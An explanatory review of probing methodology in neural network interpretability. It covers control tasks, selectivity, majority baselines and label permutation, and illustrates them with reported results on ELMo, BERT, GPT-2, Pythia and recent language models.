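# Control tasks, selectivity and baselines for interpreting probe accuracy

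## What a probe's accuracy can and cannot show

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations inside a neural network. The activations are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, and a probe is one way to find out what can be read from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers that used classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Others soon applied it to translation systems, sentence encoders and image models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes probes as among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent.

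Probes often score above 90%, but such scores are hard to interpret. Belinkov imagines an experiment with a performance of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and what to compare it to.

### How researchers train and score a probe

The network under study is the encoder. A researcher freezes it, so that its weights don't change, and runs sentences through it. At a chosen layer, or stage of computation, the researcher stores each word's representation, which is the vector of activations the encoder produces there. Each vector gets a label, usually from a corpus that linguists have annotated by hand. The researcher trains the probe on most of these labeled vectors and measures its accuracy on the rest. As Belinkov points out, this accuracy depends on the encoder, the probe and the dataset used to train each, although papers usually report it as a fact about the encoder.

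Researchers developed many of the comparisons on three older encoders. ELMo (2018) builds a vector for each word from its spelling, then passes these vectors through two recurrent layers that read the sentence in both directions. BERT (2018) is a transformer trained to predict hidden words in a sentence. GPT-2 (2019) is a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text from what came before.

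Two tasks recur with them. Part-of-speech (POS) tagging assigns each word a label such as noun or verb. Dependency edge prediction links each word to the word it depends on grammatically: in "the dog chased the cat", both "dog" and "cat" depend on "chased". That sentence has five word tokens but four word types, since "the" occurs twice. A type is a distinct word of the vocabulary and a token is one occurrence of it. (Engineers also use "token" for the pieces into which a language model splits its text, which may be shorter than a word.)

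The simplest probes are linear. For a representation vector h, a linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where the matrix A and the offset b turn h into one score per label and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more hidden layers. With one hidden layer, it computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe combine features in ways that no single weighted sum can. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained both kinds on ELMo's first recurrent layer to assign 45 part-of-speech tags. The linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and the MLP 97.3%. The gap was larger on dependency edges, where the MLP reached 92.3% and a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0%.

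Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the usual score for classification tasks. For yes-or-no properties, many papers instead use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. For numeric properties, the common score is R², which is one minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations from the mean, so always predicting the mean gives 0.

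None of these scores is comparable across different properties. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) recovered the speaker's identity from a speech model with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but they warn against drawing a definite conclusion about which of the two shapes the representation more.

A network with dozens of layers also has dozens of places to probe. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the habits of picking a middle layer by rule of thumb and of training a probe on every layer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does the latter. It fits a logistic regression (a linear probe for a two-way label) at each layer of a language model and keeps the layer with the highest AUROC.

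### Four sources of a high score

In a hypothetical study, a researcher probes an encoder for tense, and the probe correctly labels 95% of held-out sentences as past or present. At least four different situations would produce that accuracy.

The encoder may have learned something about tense in training. "Every week they put the chairs away" and "last week they put the chairs away" contain the same verb form, and only the context shows the tense. An encoder trained to predict text might give the two occurrences of "put" vectors that differ in a regular way, and the probe would then detect that difference. Researchers who use probes usually want to show that the encoder has learned the property in this way.

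The information may also have already been in the input. If nearly every past-tense sentence in the dataset contains "yesterday" or a word ending in "-ed", a simple count of those strings would reach 95% accuracy without any network. A probe could then score just as well even if the encoder only passed its input along.

The probe may instead have learned which tense goes with each verb form from its own training labels. Suppose the representation makes it easy to tell which verb form a sentence contains, and the same few hundred forms appear in both the training and test sentences. The probe can then store a list in its weights that pairs "went" with past, "goes" with present, and so on. It would need the representation only to identify the verb form, because the annotators' labels supplied the tense.

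Finally, the score may come from chance or from leaky data. If 95% of the test sentences are in the past tense, a probe can score 95% by predicting "past" every time. A probe can also score well because the test sentences are near copies of training sentences.

In practice these sources mix, and the second and third are especially hard to separate, because a probe can memorise labels only if the input contains something to link them to. Shen and colleagues describe a probe that predicts grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Since many words almost always belong to one category, the probe may be recognising the word and inferring the category from it. Words whose category depends on context are more informative. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the example of "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb elsewhere.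 They also note that such ambiguity is not very common, so word identity can explain most of a part-of-speech score.

Careful data design removes some of these possibilities. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) splits the data so that words tied to the target labels do not appear in both the training and test sets, which prevents a probe from relying on a stored list of those words. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs each question about cause and effect with a twin that reverses the direction, and keeps both twins on the same side of the split. Some cues remain despite such precautions. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* compares correct and corrupted versions of the same problem, but the two versions still differ in digits, magnitude and length, and those differences correlate with the label.

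### The lossless-encoding argument

A more general reason to distrust accuracy on its own is that, as Hewitt and Liang wrote, "a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task" as long as the representation is a lossless encoding of the input.

If an encoder is lossless, no two inputs share a representation, so some function maps each representation back to its input. Any property that can be computed from the input can therefore be computed from the representation, by applying this inverse function first. A probe flexible enough to approximate the combined function, with enough labelled examples to find it, will also predict the property correctly on new data. This is true regardless of what the encoder learned, even if its weights are random, and it applies to tense as well as to whether a sentence has an even number of letters.

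In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT gives every word in every sentence a unique vector, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Under this assumption, BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself, because a function of the sentence cannot add information and a reversible one cannot lose any. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar uniqueness property for decoder-only transformers, which include GPT-2 and the Llama models but not BERT. If the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, the probability that two different prompts share a final vector is zero before training, and gradient descent keeps it at zero, so the property does not come from training.

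They also looked for collisions in practice and found none in about five billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. Their algorithm then recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the activations of a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

Some probing results are still informative. Distinct vectors can lie very close together, and at the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B the nearest two prompts were 0.001 apart. The recovery algorithm runs candidate tokens through the encoder until one matches, which an ordinary probe cannot do. Pimentel and colleagues concede that a probe might need an unreasonably large dataset even to learn to map vectors to words. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe, trained on almost 40,000 sentences, scored three points below their MLP on dependency edges, so a probe's limits do affect its accuracy. The argument shows that any high score depends heavily on the probe's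 expressiveness and the amount of training data, and accuracy alone does not show how heavily. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that is encoded in it. Hewitt and Liang's remedy was the control task, which gives each word a random label and measures how well the probe can learn those labels.

Early papers often took a low score to mean that the representation lacked the property, as Belinkov documents with quotations. If the encoder loses no information, that reading is wrong, because the information is present and the probe, as trained, failed to extract it. Nikolaou and colleagues draw the same conclusion. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that some of its probes did not train reliably, and it does not count those failures as evidence of absence. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a negative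 result from a linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher took the activations.

### Chance and the majority class

The oldest comparisons are with guessing. With k equally likely labels, random guessing is right 1/k of the time. When labels are unequal, a better reference is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reported it beside the accuracy of linear probes on BERT:

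| Property | Number of labels | Majority baseline | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 45 | 13.2% | 89.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 31.8% | 92.3% |
| Named entities (people, places and so on) | 19 | 86.1% | 93.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 59.3% | 85.1% |

The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy of the four and the smallest margin over the majority baseline, because most words are not part of a name. It removes about 54% of the baseline's errors, while the fine-grained part-of-speech probe removes about 88%.

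A majority baseline has no access to the input, so anything that can tell one word from another is likely to beat it, including a probe that stores a list of words and a probe on an untrained encoder. Beating the baseline by a wide margin on a large enough test set rules out constant answers and lucky guesses. It does not rule out the other three of the four sources, or leaked test examples.

Reporting only the best of many attempts can inflate a probe's accuracy. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) use a benchmark of only 48 items and report the highest accuracy over all layers and several combinations of word positions. They acknowledge that this makes their figures optimistic. Such a result should be compared with the highest accuracy the same search would find by chance, which is higher than the chance level of a single probe.

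### Encoded or used

Even if an encoder has learned to represent a property, the network may not use it. Control tasks, untrained encoders and word-only baselines cannot show whether it does, because they only compare one probe's score with another's, without testing how the rest of the network uses the property.

Ravichander and colleagues showed that a probe can detect a property that was no help in the encoder's training task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgement. A probe for tense on one of these encoders reached 82.8%, against a majority baseline of 50%. When the same encoder was trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, the probe reached 82.9%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used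 at the start of training. In a further experiment, replacing these with random vectors reduced accuracy for that type of encoder from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Current language models sometimes answer wrongly even though a probe on their activations can find the right answer. Lu and colleagues tested sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving but Mary is the nearer noun. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct picked the right person in 25% of cases, while the probe reached 90%. A larger model, Qwen3-14B Instruct, got 58% in another version of the task where the probe got everything right. There were only 24 such sentences across three languages, and choosing the best layer biases the probe figures upward, but the gaps are wide. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on cases where the model had given the wrong answer found the correct one 73.9% of the time,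 or 37 times the chance rate.

To learn whether a network uses a property, researchers have to intervene on the network. Elazar and colleagues trained a series of linear probes on BERT's final representations, deleting the directions each probe relied on before training the next, until no linear probe could beat the majority baseline. Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% when they deleted the same number of random directions. Deleting information about where phrases start, which a probe had found with 85.1% accuracy, barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). This doesn't rule out that BERT uses phrase boundaries, because it may have used them at an earlier layer, and the deletion removes only what a linear probe can find.

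Even a probe whose direction affects behaviour can rely largely on features that have little effect on the network's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of features and compared those that a truth probe weights heavily with those that the model's true-or-false answer is most sensitive to. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Deleting the shared features changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that only the probe relied on changed 6% of the answers, although it shifted the probe's output far more.

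## Control tasks: giving each word a random label

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a particular probe can learn by itself, which the lossless-encoding argument does not show. They trained probes on labels that no encoder could have learned in advance. A control task uses the same sentences and possible labels as the real task, but gives each word type one fixed random label. A probe can predict these labels only by learning each word's label from its own training data.

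### How to build a control task

The researcher draws a behaviour C(v) at random for each word type v in the vocabulary, independently of all other types. For each sentence x₁, …, x_T in the corpus, the researcher then labels each token xᵢ according to C(xᵢ), regardless of context.

For part-of-speech tagging, a behaviour is one of the 45 tags. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in proportion to their frequency among the tokens of the real data, so that common tags would tend to be common in the control task too. They add that the exact distribution isn't crucial.

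Dependency edges need a different kind of behaviour. The real label of a word is the position of the word it depends on, so a fixed label such as 12 would be invalid in a sentence of nine words. Hewitt and Liang therefore used three behaviours that work at any sentence length: attach to yourself, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word. They assigned each word type one of the three at random, with equal probability. If "the" attaches to itself and "dogs" attaches to the last word, then in "the dogs like the walk" the two occurrences of "the" get the labels 1 and 4, and "dogs" gets 5. These edges need not form a grammatical tree, but the real task also scores each edge separately.

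Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure and randomness. Structure means that the word type alone determines the label. If every token got a fresh random label, the training set would not help with the test set, and all probes would score at chance there. Randomness means that one type's label gives no information about another's. If all words ending in "-ly" shared a label, for example, the probe could learn one rule about endings and apply it to words it had never met, and the encoder might already represent that ending.

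This method works for any task with one label per word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) applies it to part-of-speech tags in six African languages. The paper does not use it for news topics, because a topic label belongs to a whole article rather than to a word type.

### A vocabulary of five words

A small invented language with five words and three tags (determiner, noun and verb) shows how the numbers arise. The training sentences are "dogs walk", "the dogs walk" and "dogs like the walk". The test sentences are "the cats like the dogs" and "the dogs like the walk". "Walk" is a verb twice in the training set and a noun once, and "cats" occurs only in the test set.

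Of the nine training tokens, four are nouns, three are verbs and two are determiners. The researcher therefore draws each word's control tag with probabilities 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. One possible draw is:

| Word type | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | determiner |
| walk | verb or noun | noun |
| like | verb | noun |
| cats | noun | verb |

With this draw, the control labels of "the dogs like the walk" are verb, determiner, noun, verb, noun.

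Suppose a probe stores only each word's most frequent training label and gives new words the most common label overall. On the real task it gets nine of the ten test tokens right. It wrongly tags "walk" as a verb but correctly tags the new word "cats" as a noun. It also gets nine right on the control task, because it has stored the label of every word seen in training and mislabels only "cats".

Suppose instead that the representation contains only each word's grammatical role in the sentence, so the probe cannot tell "dogs" from "cats". The probe can still get all ten tokens right on the real task. On the control task, it does best by learning that determiners usually have the label verb, nouns the label determiner, and verbs the label noun. This gives eight correct answers, with errors on "cats" and "walk". The score is this high only because the language is so small that a word's role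 almost identifies the word. With tens of thousands of word types, knowing the role would help little on the control task.

### The ceiling on control accuracy

No probe can know the random label of a word that was missing from its training data. Let s be the share of test tokens whose type occurs in the training set, and let c be the accuracy of guessing on the remaining tokens. The highest accuracy to expect on the control task is then

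s + (1 − s)c.

In the invented language, s is 0.9 and the best guess for a new word is "noun", which is right with probability 4/9. Averaged over many random draws, the ceiling is 0.9 + 0.1 × 4/9, or about 94%. In the draw above, the guess is wrong, so the ceiling is 90%.

Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, an English corpus annotated by linguists, with about 950,000 training tokens. In a corpus of that size, most test tokens belong to word types seen in training. If 97% do, and a guess is right 13% of the time for the rest, the ceiling is 97.4%. The true value must be close to this. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, rebuilt the control task on the same corpus, and one of their probes reached 97.2% on the test set. That probe used ELMo's context-independent word vectors, taken from below the recurrent layers.

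A control task does not show how much a probe can memorise if s is zero. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two open language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, to predict how probable a token or short token sequence is. They put different sequences in the training and test sets, so the control probes had no stored values to recall. The control probes' R² was below zero at every stage of the language models' training, so selectivity, the real score minus the control score, was higher than the real score. In such a design, the control score is low because of how the data were split, and the probe may still be able to memorise a lot.

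### Selectivity on ELMo

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. To measure it, a researcher trains two probes of the same design on the same representations, one with the real labels and one with the random labels. Hewitt and Liang did this for ELMo's first recurrent layer. The MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and none of the probes had any regularisation (measures that restrain what a probe can learn). Percentages are accuracies, and selectivity is in percentage points:

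| Probe | POS: real | POS: control | POS: selectivity | Edges: real | Edges: control | Edges: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for edges) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the one-layer MLP is just 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it scores 21.6 points higher on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on the real task may come from the MLP's expressiveness. They measured accuracy on the development set, which they also used to decide when to stop training. Voita and Titov got nearly the same result for this MLP on the separate test set, with 97.7% on the real task and 92.7% on the control.

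The linear probe also memorises a good deal, even though it is much smaller than the one-layer MLP. It has only about 46,000 weights, one for each combination of a tag and one of the 1,024 numbers in an ELMo vector, while the MLP has over a million. Accuracy is measured over tokens, and a few frequent words make up a large part of any text. A probe can therefore score well on the control task by learning the labels of those words, even if it gets most of the rare ones wrong.

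On dependency edges, the one-layer MLP learned the random attachments slightly better than it learned English syntax, partly because the random attachments are simpler. Each word type follows one of three rules, whereas in the real task the probe must choose among all the words in the sentence, about 24 on average. The bilinear probe's selectivity of 6.6 and the linear probe's 26.0 come from control tasks of different difficulty, so we can't conclude from them that the bilinear probe relies more on memory.

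Linear probes are also more selective on newer language models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested 25 models in six languages, from BERT to models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They probed for a word's dictionary form and for its inflection, such as past tense or plural. MLP probes were often more accurate on the dictionary form, but on average they were less selective than linear probes on both tasks, though for inflection the difference varied widely between models.

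### Making a probe more selective

Hewitt and Liang then tried five ways of limiting what a probe can learn, to see whether any would reduce accuracy on the control task without reducing it on the real task.

The most reliable was to make the probe smaller. For an MLP this means fewer hidden units. For a linear probe it means limiting the rank of its weight matrix, which forces the representation through a small set of numbers before the probe assigns a label. An MLP with 10 hidden units was enough for part-of-speech tagging and one with 50 was enough for dependency edges, with little loss of accuracy. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the usual probes, with hundreds of units or a thousand, are much larger than they need to be. Voita and Titov's results for a one-layer MLP on the same ELMo layer show the gradual effect of size:

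| Hidden units | POS: real | POS: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 92.7% | 5.0 |
| 500 | 97.5% | 91.6% | 5.9 |
| 250 | 97.5% | 89.9% | 7.6 |
| 100 | 97.6% | 86.4% | 11.2 |
| 50 | 97.6% | 82.0% | 15.6 |

The encoder and its representations are identical in every row, so a selectivity figure means little without a description of the probe.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also raised selectivity, especially on dependency edges. But the right strength was hard to predict, so Hewitt and Liang had to search for it.

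Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang argue that this is because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. But a smaller training set also contains fewer word types, which lowers the maximum control accuracy any probe can reach. Selectivity would therefore rise somewhat even if the probe were just as good at memorising. On dependency edges, smaller training sets considerably reduced accuracy on the real task. When Wang and colleagues cut the training data for their linear probes on Pythia-410M to a sixty-fourth, part-of-speech accuracy also fell, from a median of 82% over the stages of the encoder's training to 72%.

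Dropout sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden values to zero at each training step. It was the most popular way of regularising probes at the time, but it did not make the part-of-speech MLPs more selective. With 40% dropout, selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 for the one-layer MLP and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the two-layer MLP. Dropout did improve the bilinear probe for dependency edges, raising its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 and its accuracy from 89.0% to 90.4%.

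Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, had little effect on part-of-speech tagging but made the MLPs for dependency edges somewhat more selective.

From these experiments, Hewitt and Liang picked one setting for each probe by hand:

| Task and probe | Setting | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS, linear | rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| POS, one-layer MLP | 10 or 45 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
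| POS, two-layer MLP | 10 or 45 hidden units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |
| Edges, bilinear | weight decay 0.01 | 91.0% | 83.1% | 7.9 |
| Edges, one-layer MLP | weight decay 0.1 | 90.5% | 84.3% | 6.2 |
| Edges, two-layer MLP | weight decay 0.1 or 50 hidden units | 92.8% | 89.8% | 3.0 |

(Where the table gives two settings, different passages of the paper disagree.)

On part-of-speech tagging, making the probes more selective lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On dependency edges, the one-layer MLP lost 1.8 points and was then less accurate and less selective than the bilinear probe. The two-layer MLP lost 1.1 points but was still the most accurate of the three. Hewitt and Liang infer from this that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and they allow that an MLP may be the better choice in such cases.

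Selectivity provides no rule for how much accuracy to give up. For example, the bilinear probe with dropout was more than twice as selective as the one in the table and only 0.6 points less accurate. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue against maximising either accuracy or simplicity alone. In their part-of-speech experiments, the simplest probes worked best on vectors that contain only a word's identity, so a researcher who cared only about simplicity would rank those vectors above BERT's. They propose training many probes, plotting accuracy against complexity, and keeping every probe that no other probe beats on both.

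### Names that end in -s

Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten one-layer MLPs on part-of-speech tagging and compared their errors by hand to see whether selective and unselective probes make different mistakes.

The MLPs' biggest advantage was in telling adjectives from nouns. In "rental equipment", the corpus labels "rental" as an adjective. The MLPs predicted this label, while the linear probes predicted noun. The distinction is subtle because many English phrases consist of two nouns in a row.

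The linear probes were much better than the MLPs at recognising singular proper nouns. The MLPs often labelled a name as plural if it ended in -s, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." and "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co.", although the corpus treats both as singular. Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that the MLP detects signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately, then combines them into "plural proper noun". A linear probe is less able to combine features like this. If they are right, the MLP made this distinction itself, so its results would give a misleading picture of what ELMo represents.

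*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the paper, calls the general difficulty the "probe confounder problem". A probe can combine several signals, some unrelated to the property under study, and use its training labels to memorise arbitrary distinctions based on them. The errors on company names show more clearly that the probe combines signals than that it memorises, because the MLP seems to have applied a rule about word endings too widely. A control task does not test for such rules, since its labels are unrelated to how words end.

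### What low selectivity shows

Low selectivity shows that a probe of this design can learn random word labels almost as well as the real ones. The control score comes from a separate probe, with its own weights and trained on the random labels, so we can't use it to determine whether the first probe memorised the real labels.

Suppose a representation of the invented language contains both the identity of each word and its grammatical role, and the probe can use either. On the real task, the probe learns to use the role and gets ten out of ten. On the control task, where the role is of little use, it memorises a list of words and their labels and gets nine out of ten. Its selectivity is 10 points, half of what it was when the representation contained only the role, even though on the real task the probe uses the role and memorises nothing with either representation.

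Hewitt and Liang's claims are mostly this cautious. When they compared two layers of ELMo, the less selective layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy, possibly because probes on that layer relied more on word identity. The blog post adds that the result does not confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question". Barez and colleagues likewise write that when selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether a probe exploited spurious features. Pimentel and colleagues go further and call the choice between a representation that encodes structure and a probe that learned the task a false dichotomy.

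Low selectivity can result from an encoder that makes words easy to identify, as well as from an overly powerful probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. An MLP probe reached 69.6% accuracy on the trained network and 45.7% on the random-weight copy, while a linear probe reached 48.8% and 35.8%. GPT-2 cannot have learned the random labels, but its training made them easier for both probes to learn.

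Selectivity can also be low because of the real task itself. Li and Subramani found that linear probes identified a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers of English models, but selectivity stayed close to zero. For inflection, selectivity was between 40 and 60 points. They conclude that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy on dictionary forms, although they mention that the much larger number of possible labels may account for part of the difference. Even an encoder that perfectly preserved the identity of every word would give a selectivity near zero on this task, because almost every word form has a single dictionary form, so the real task, like the control task, assigns one fixed label to each word type.

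Selectivity can be negative throughout a model's training. Wang and colleagues found this in Pythia models for linear probes that predicted how far a word is from the word it depends on and how deep it sits in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both properties vary with the sentence, so they are hard to predict from the word alone, whereas the random labels depend only on the word. Selectivity stayed below zero but rose during training, which suggests that the models were learning something about these properties.

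High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe memorised individual words, but the information may already have been in the input. Real part-of-speech tags follow patterns that random labels lack. Many words ending in "-ed" are verbs, for instance, and a probe can learn that from spelling without storing each word. When Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's spelling-based word vectors through untrained recurrent layers, a linear probe still had a selectivity of 20.6.

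## What to randomise: words, positions, sequences or examples

Hewitt and Liang's control task suits properties of words, but many properties that researchers now probe for are not properties of words. The answer to a multiple-choice question, for example, belongs to the whole question, and the number of open brackets belongs to a position in a string. To build a control for such a property, a researcher has to decide whether to assign random labels to word types, positions, whole sequences or single examples, because this choice determines whether the control can detect memorisation.

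### Control tasks and label permutation

In a control task, every occurrence of "dog" gets the same random label. Label permutation instead shuffles the real labels across individual examples, so one occurrence of "dog" may be labelled a verb and the next a determiner. Nothing in the training set then helps to predict the test labels.

For example, suppose a task has ten equally common labels, and 95% of the test tokens belong to word types that occur in the training set. Two probes each score 97% on the real task. The strong probe can store a label for every word type in the training set, while the weak probe can store labels only for the most common words, which make up 60% of the test tokens. Both guess on the remaining tokens and are right one time in ten. On the control task, the strong probe scores 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 95.5%, and the weak probe scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.1, or 64%.

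When labels are permuted, a test label is independent of the representation and the training data. If the probe predicts label k for a share qₖ of the test examples, and label k makes up a share pₖ of the test labels, the expected accuracy is the sum of qₖpₖ over all labels. Whatever the probe's capacity, this is 10% for ten equally common labels, and at most the share of the most common label when some are more common than others.

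| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Permuted labels | Real minus permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 97% | 95.5% | 1.5 | 10% | 87 |
| Weak | 97% | 64% | 33 | 10% | 87 |

The control task separates the two probes by more than 30 points, but permuting the labels doesn't separate them. Although a strong probe may fit permuted labels better than a weak one on the training examples, researchers compute selectivity on held-out data, where selectivity against permuted labels is just accuracy minus chance.

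Several recent papers nevertheless cite Hewitt and Liang for label permutation or something equivalent. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (Kokot and Poelman, 2025) describes the method as comparing real and shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shuffles labels between sequences, and *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) draws a random label for each question. *Cosine Misleads* attributes any above-chance control score to probe capacity, but in its design extra capacity cannot raise the expected score on held-out questions.

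### What permutation can detect

Permutation is the right way to test whether a score could have arisen by chance. Retraining the probe on many different shuffles shows the range of scores the procedure gives when there is nothing to find, which is the basis of a significance test. Each shuffled run must repeat the whole procedure, including any search for the best layer.

Permuting the labels can also expose mistakes. If a probe trained on shuffled labels does much better than chance on held-out data, something other than the property is making the labels predictable. For instance, the test labels may have influenced the choice of features.

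Kokot and Poelman's results may include a case of this. They probed Glot500-m, a multilingual encoder, for the distinction between yes/no questions and questions that ask for content, such as a name or a time. Their dataset covers seven languages, with nearly equal numbers of the two types in each, and they trained three controls on shuffled labels. They report selectivity as a ratio, (real accuracy − control accuracy) / control accuracy, so one can calculate the control accuracy from the selectivity and the real accuracy. For English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Russian, it is about 50%, as expected.

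For Arabic, a real accuracy of 85.7% and a ratio of 0.20 imply a control accuracy of about 71%. An unbalanced test set or an error in the shuffling could produce a control score this high. The paper suggests that simple word statistics beat the probe in Arabic because the language marks questions with unambiguous particles. That may be right, but the high control score needs an explanation first.

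Shuffling labels across individual examples misses a common kind of leak, in which the test set contains near copies of training questions. A probe trained on the real labels can score higher by recognising these copies, but after a shuffle each copy has its own unrelated label, so the control stays at chance. To expose the leak, the researcher has to give all copies of a question the same random label, so that a probe that recognises copies scores above chance.

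### Labels for positions in a chain of reasoning

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used positions as the unit. They let LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step on 25 tasks and stored the activations at every token of the reasoning. They then copied each stored vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. If the model gave the correct answer, they labelled the vector "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

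Vectors from early in the reasoning are recovering more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by detecting a vector's position in the reasoning, without detecting anything about the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to measure this.

The "origin control" gives all vectors at the same position one fixed random label. For example, every vector at position 12 might be labelled "recovering" and every vector at position 13 "failed". This is the direct counterpart of a word-type control task, because positions recur across questions and a probe can learn their labels on some questions and apply them to others.

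The "within-position control" shuffles the real labels among the vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer depend on the question. A probe can therefore beat chance only by predicting the success rate of each position.

The table gives the mean AUROC over the 25 tasks:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
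| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The within-position control addresses the original worry more directly. Probes score barely above 0.5 on it, so differences in success rate between positions explain little of their performance. They score higher on the origin control partly because the highest possible score is higher there. A probe that identified the exact position of every vector would reach an AUROC of 1 on the origin control, because the position fixes the label. Position information alone would give a much lower score on the within-position control, since recovering and failed vectors can occur at the same position.

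Fixed random labels are useful only if the same units occur in training and testing. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested each probe on the 24 tasks it had not been trained on. The random label of position 12 in one task is unrelated to its label in another, so they dropped the origin control for this experiment and kept the within-position control. That control averaged 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

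### Labels for whole sequences

Jiang trained small networks on three kinds of symbol strings and probed them for a quantity that changes with every symbol. In the parity task, the quantity is whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the Dyck task, it is the number of brackets currently open. In the S₃ task, each symbol stands for a way of reordering three objects, and the quantity is the combined reordering so far, which has six possible values.

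A control task that gives each symbol a fixed label would be of little use here. Parity strings contain only two symbols, so any probe that can tell a zero from a one would get every control label right. Jiang instead swapped whole sequences of labels between strings. This preserves how labels follow one another and how they depend on position. In the Dyck task, for example, the number of open brackets is always odd after an odd number of symbols, so position alone narrows the possible labels.

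| Task | Guessing among equal labels | Predictable from position | Exchanged labels | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.8–50.2% | at least 99.97% |
| Dyck | 9.1% | 24.2% | 24.2–24.3% | 100% |
| S₃ | 16.7% | 17.7% | 17.5–17.9% | at least 93.8% |

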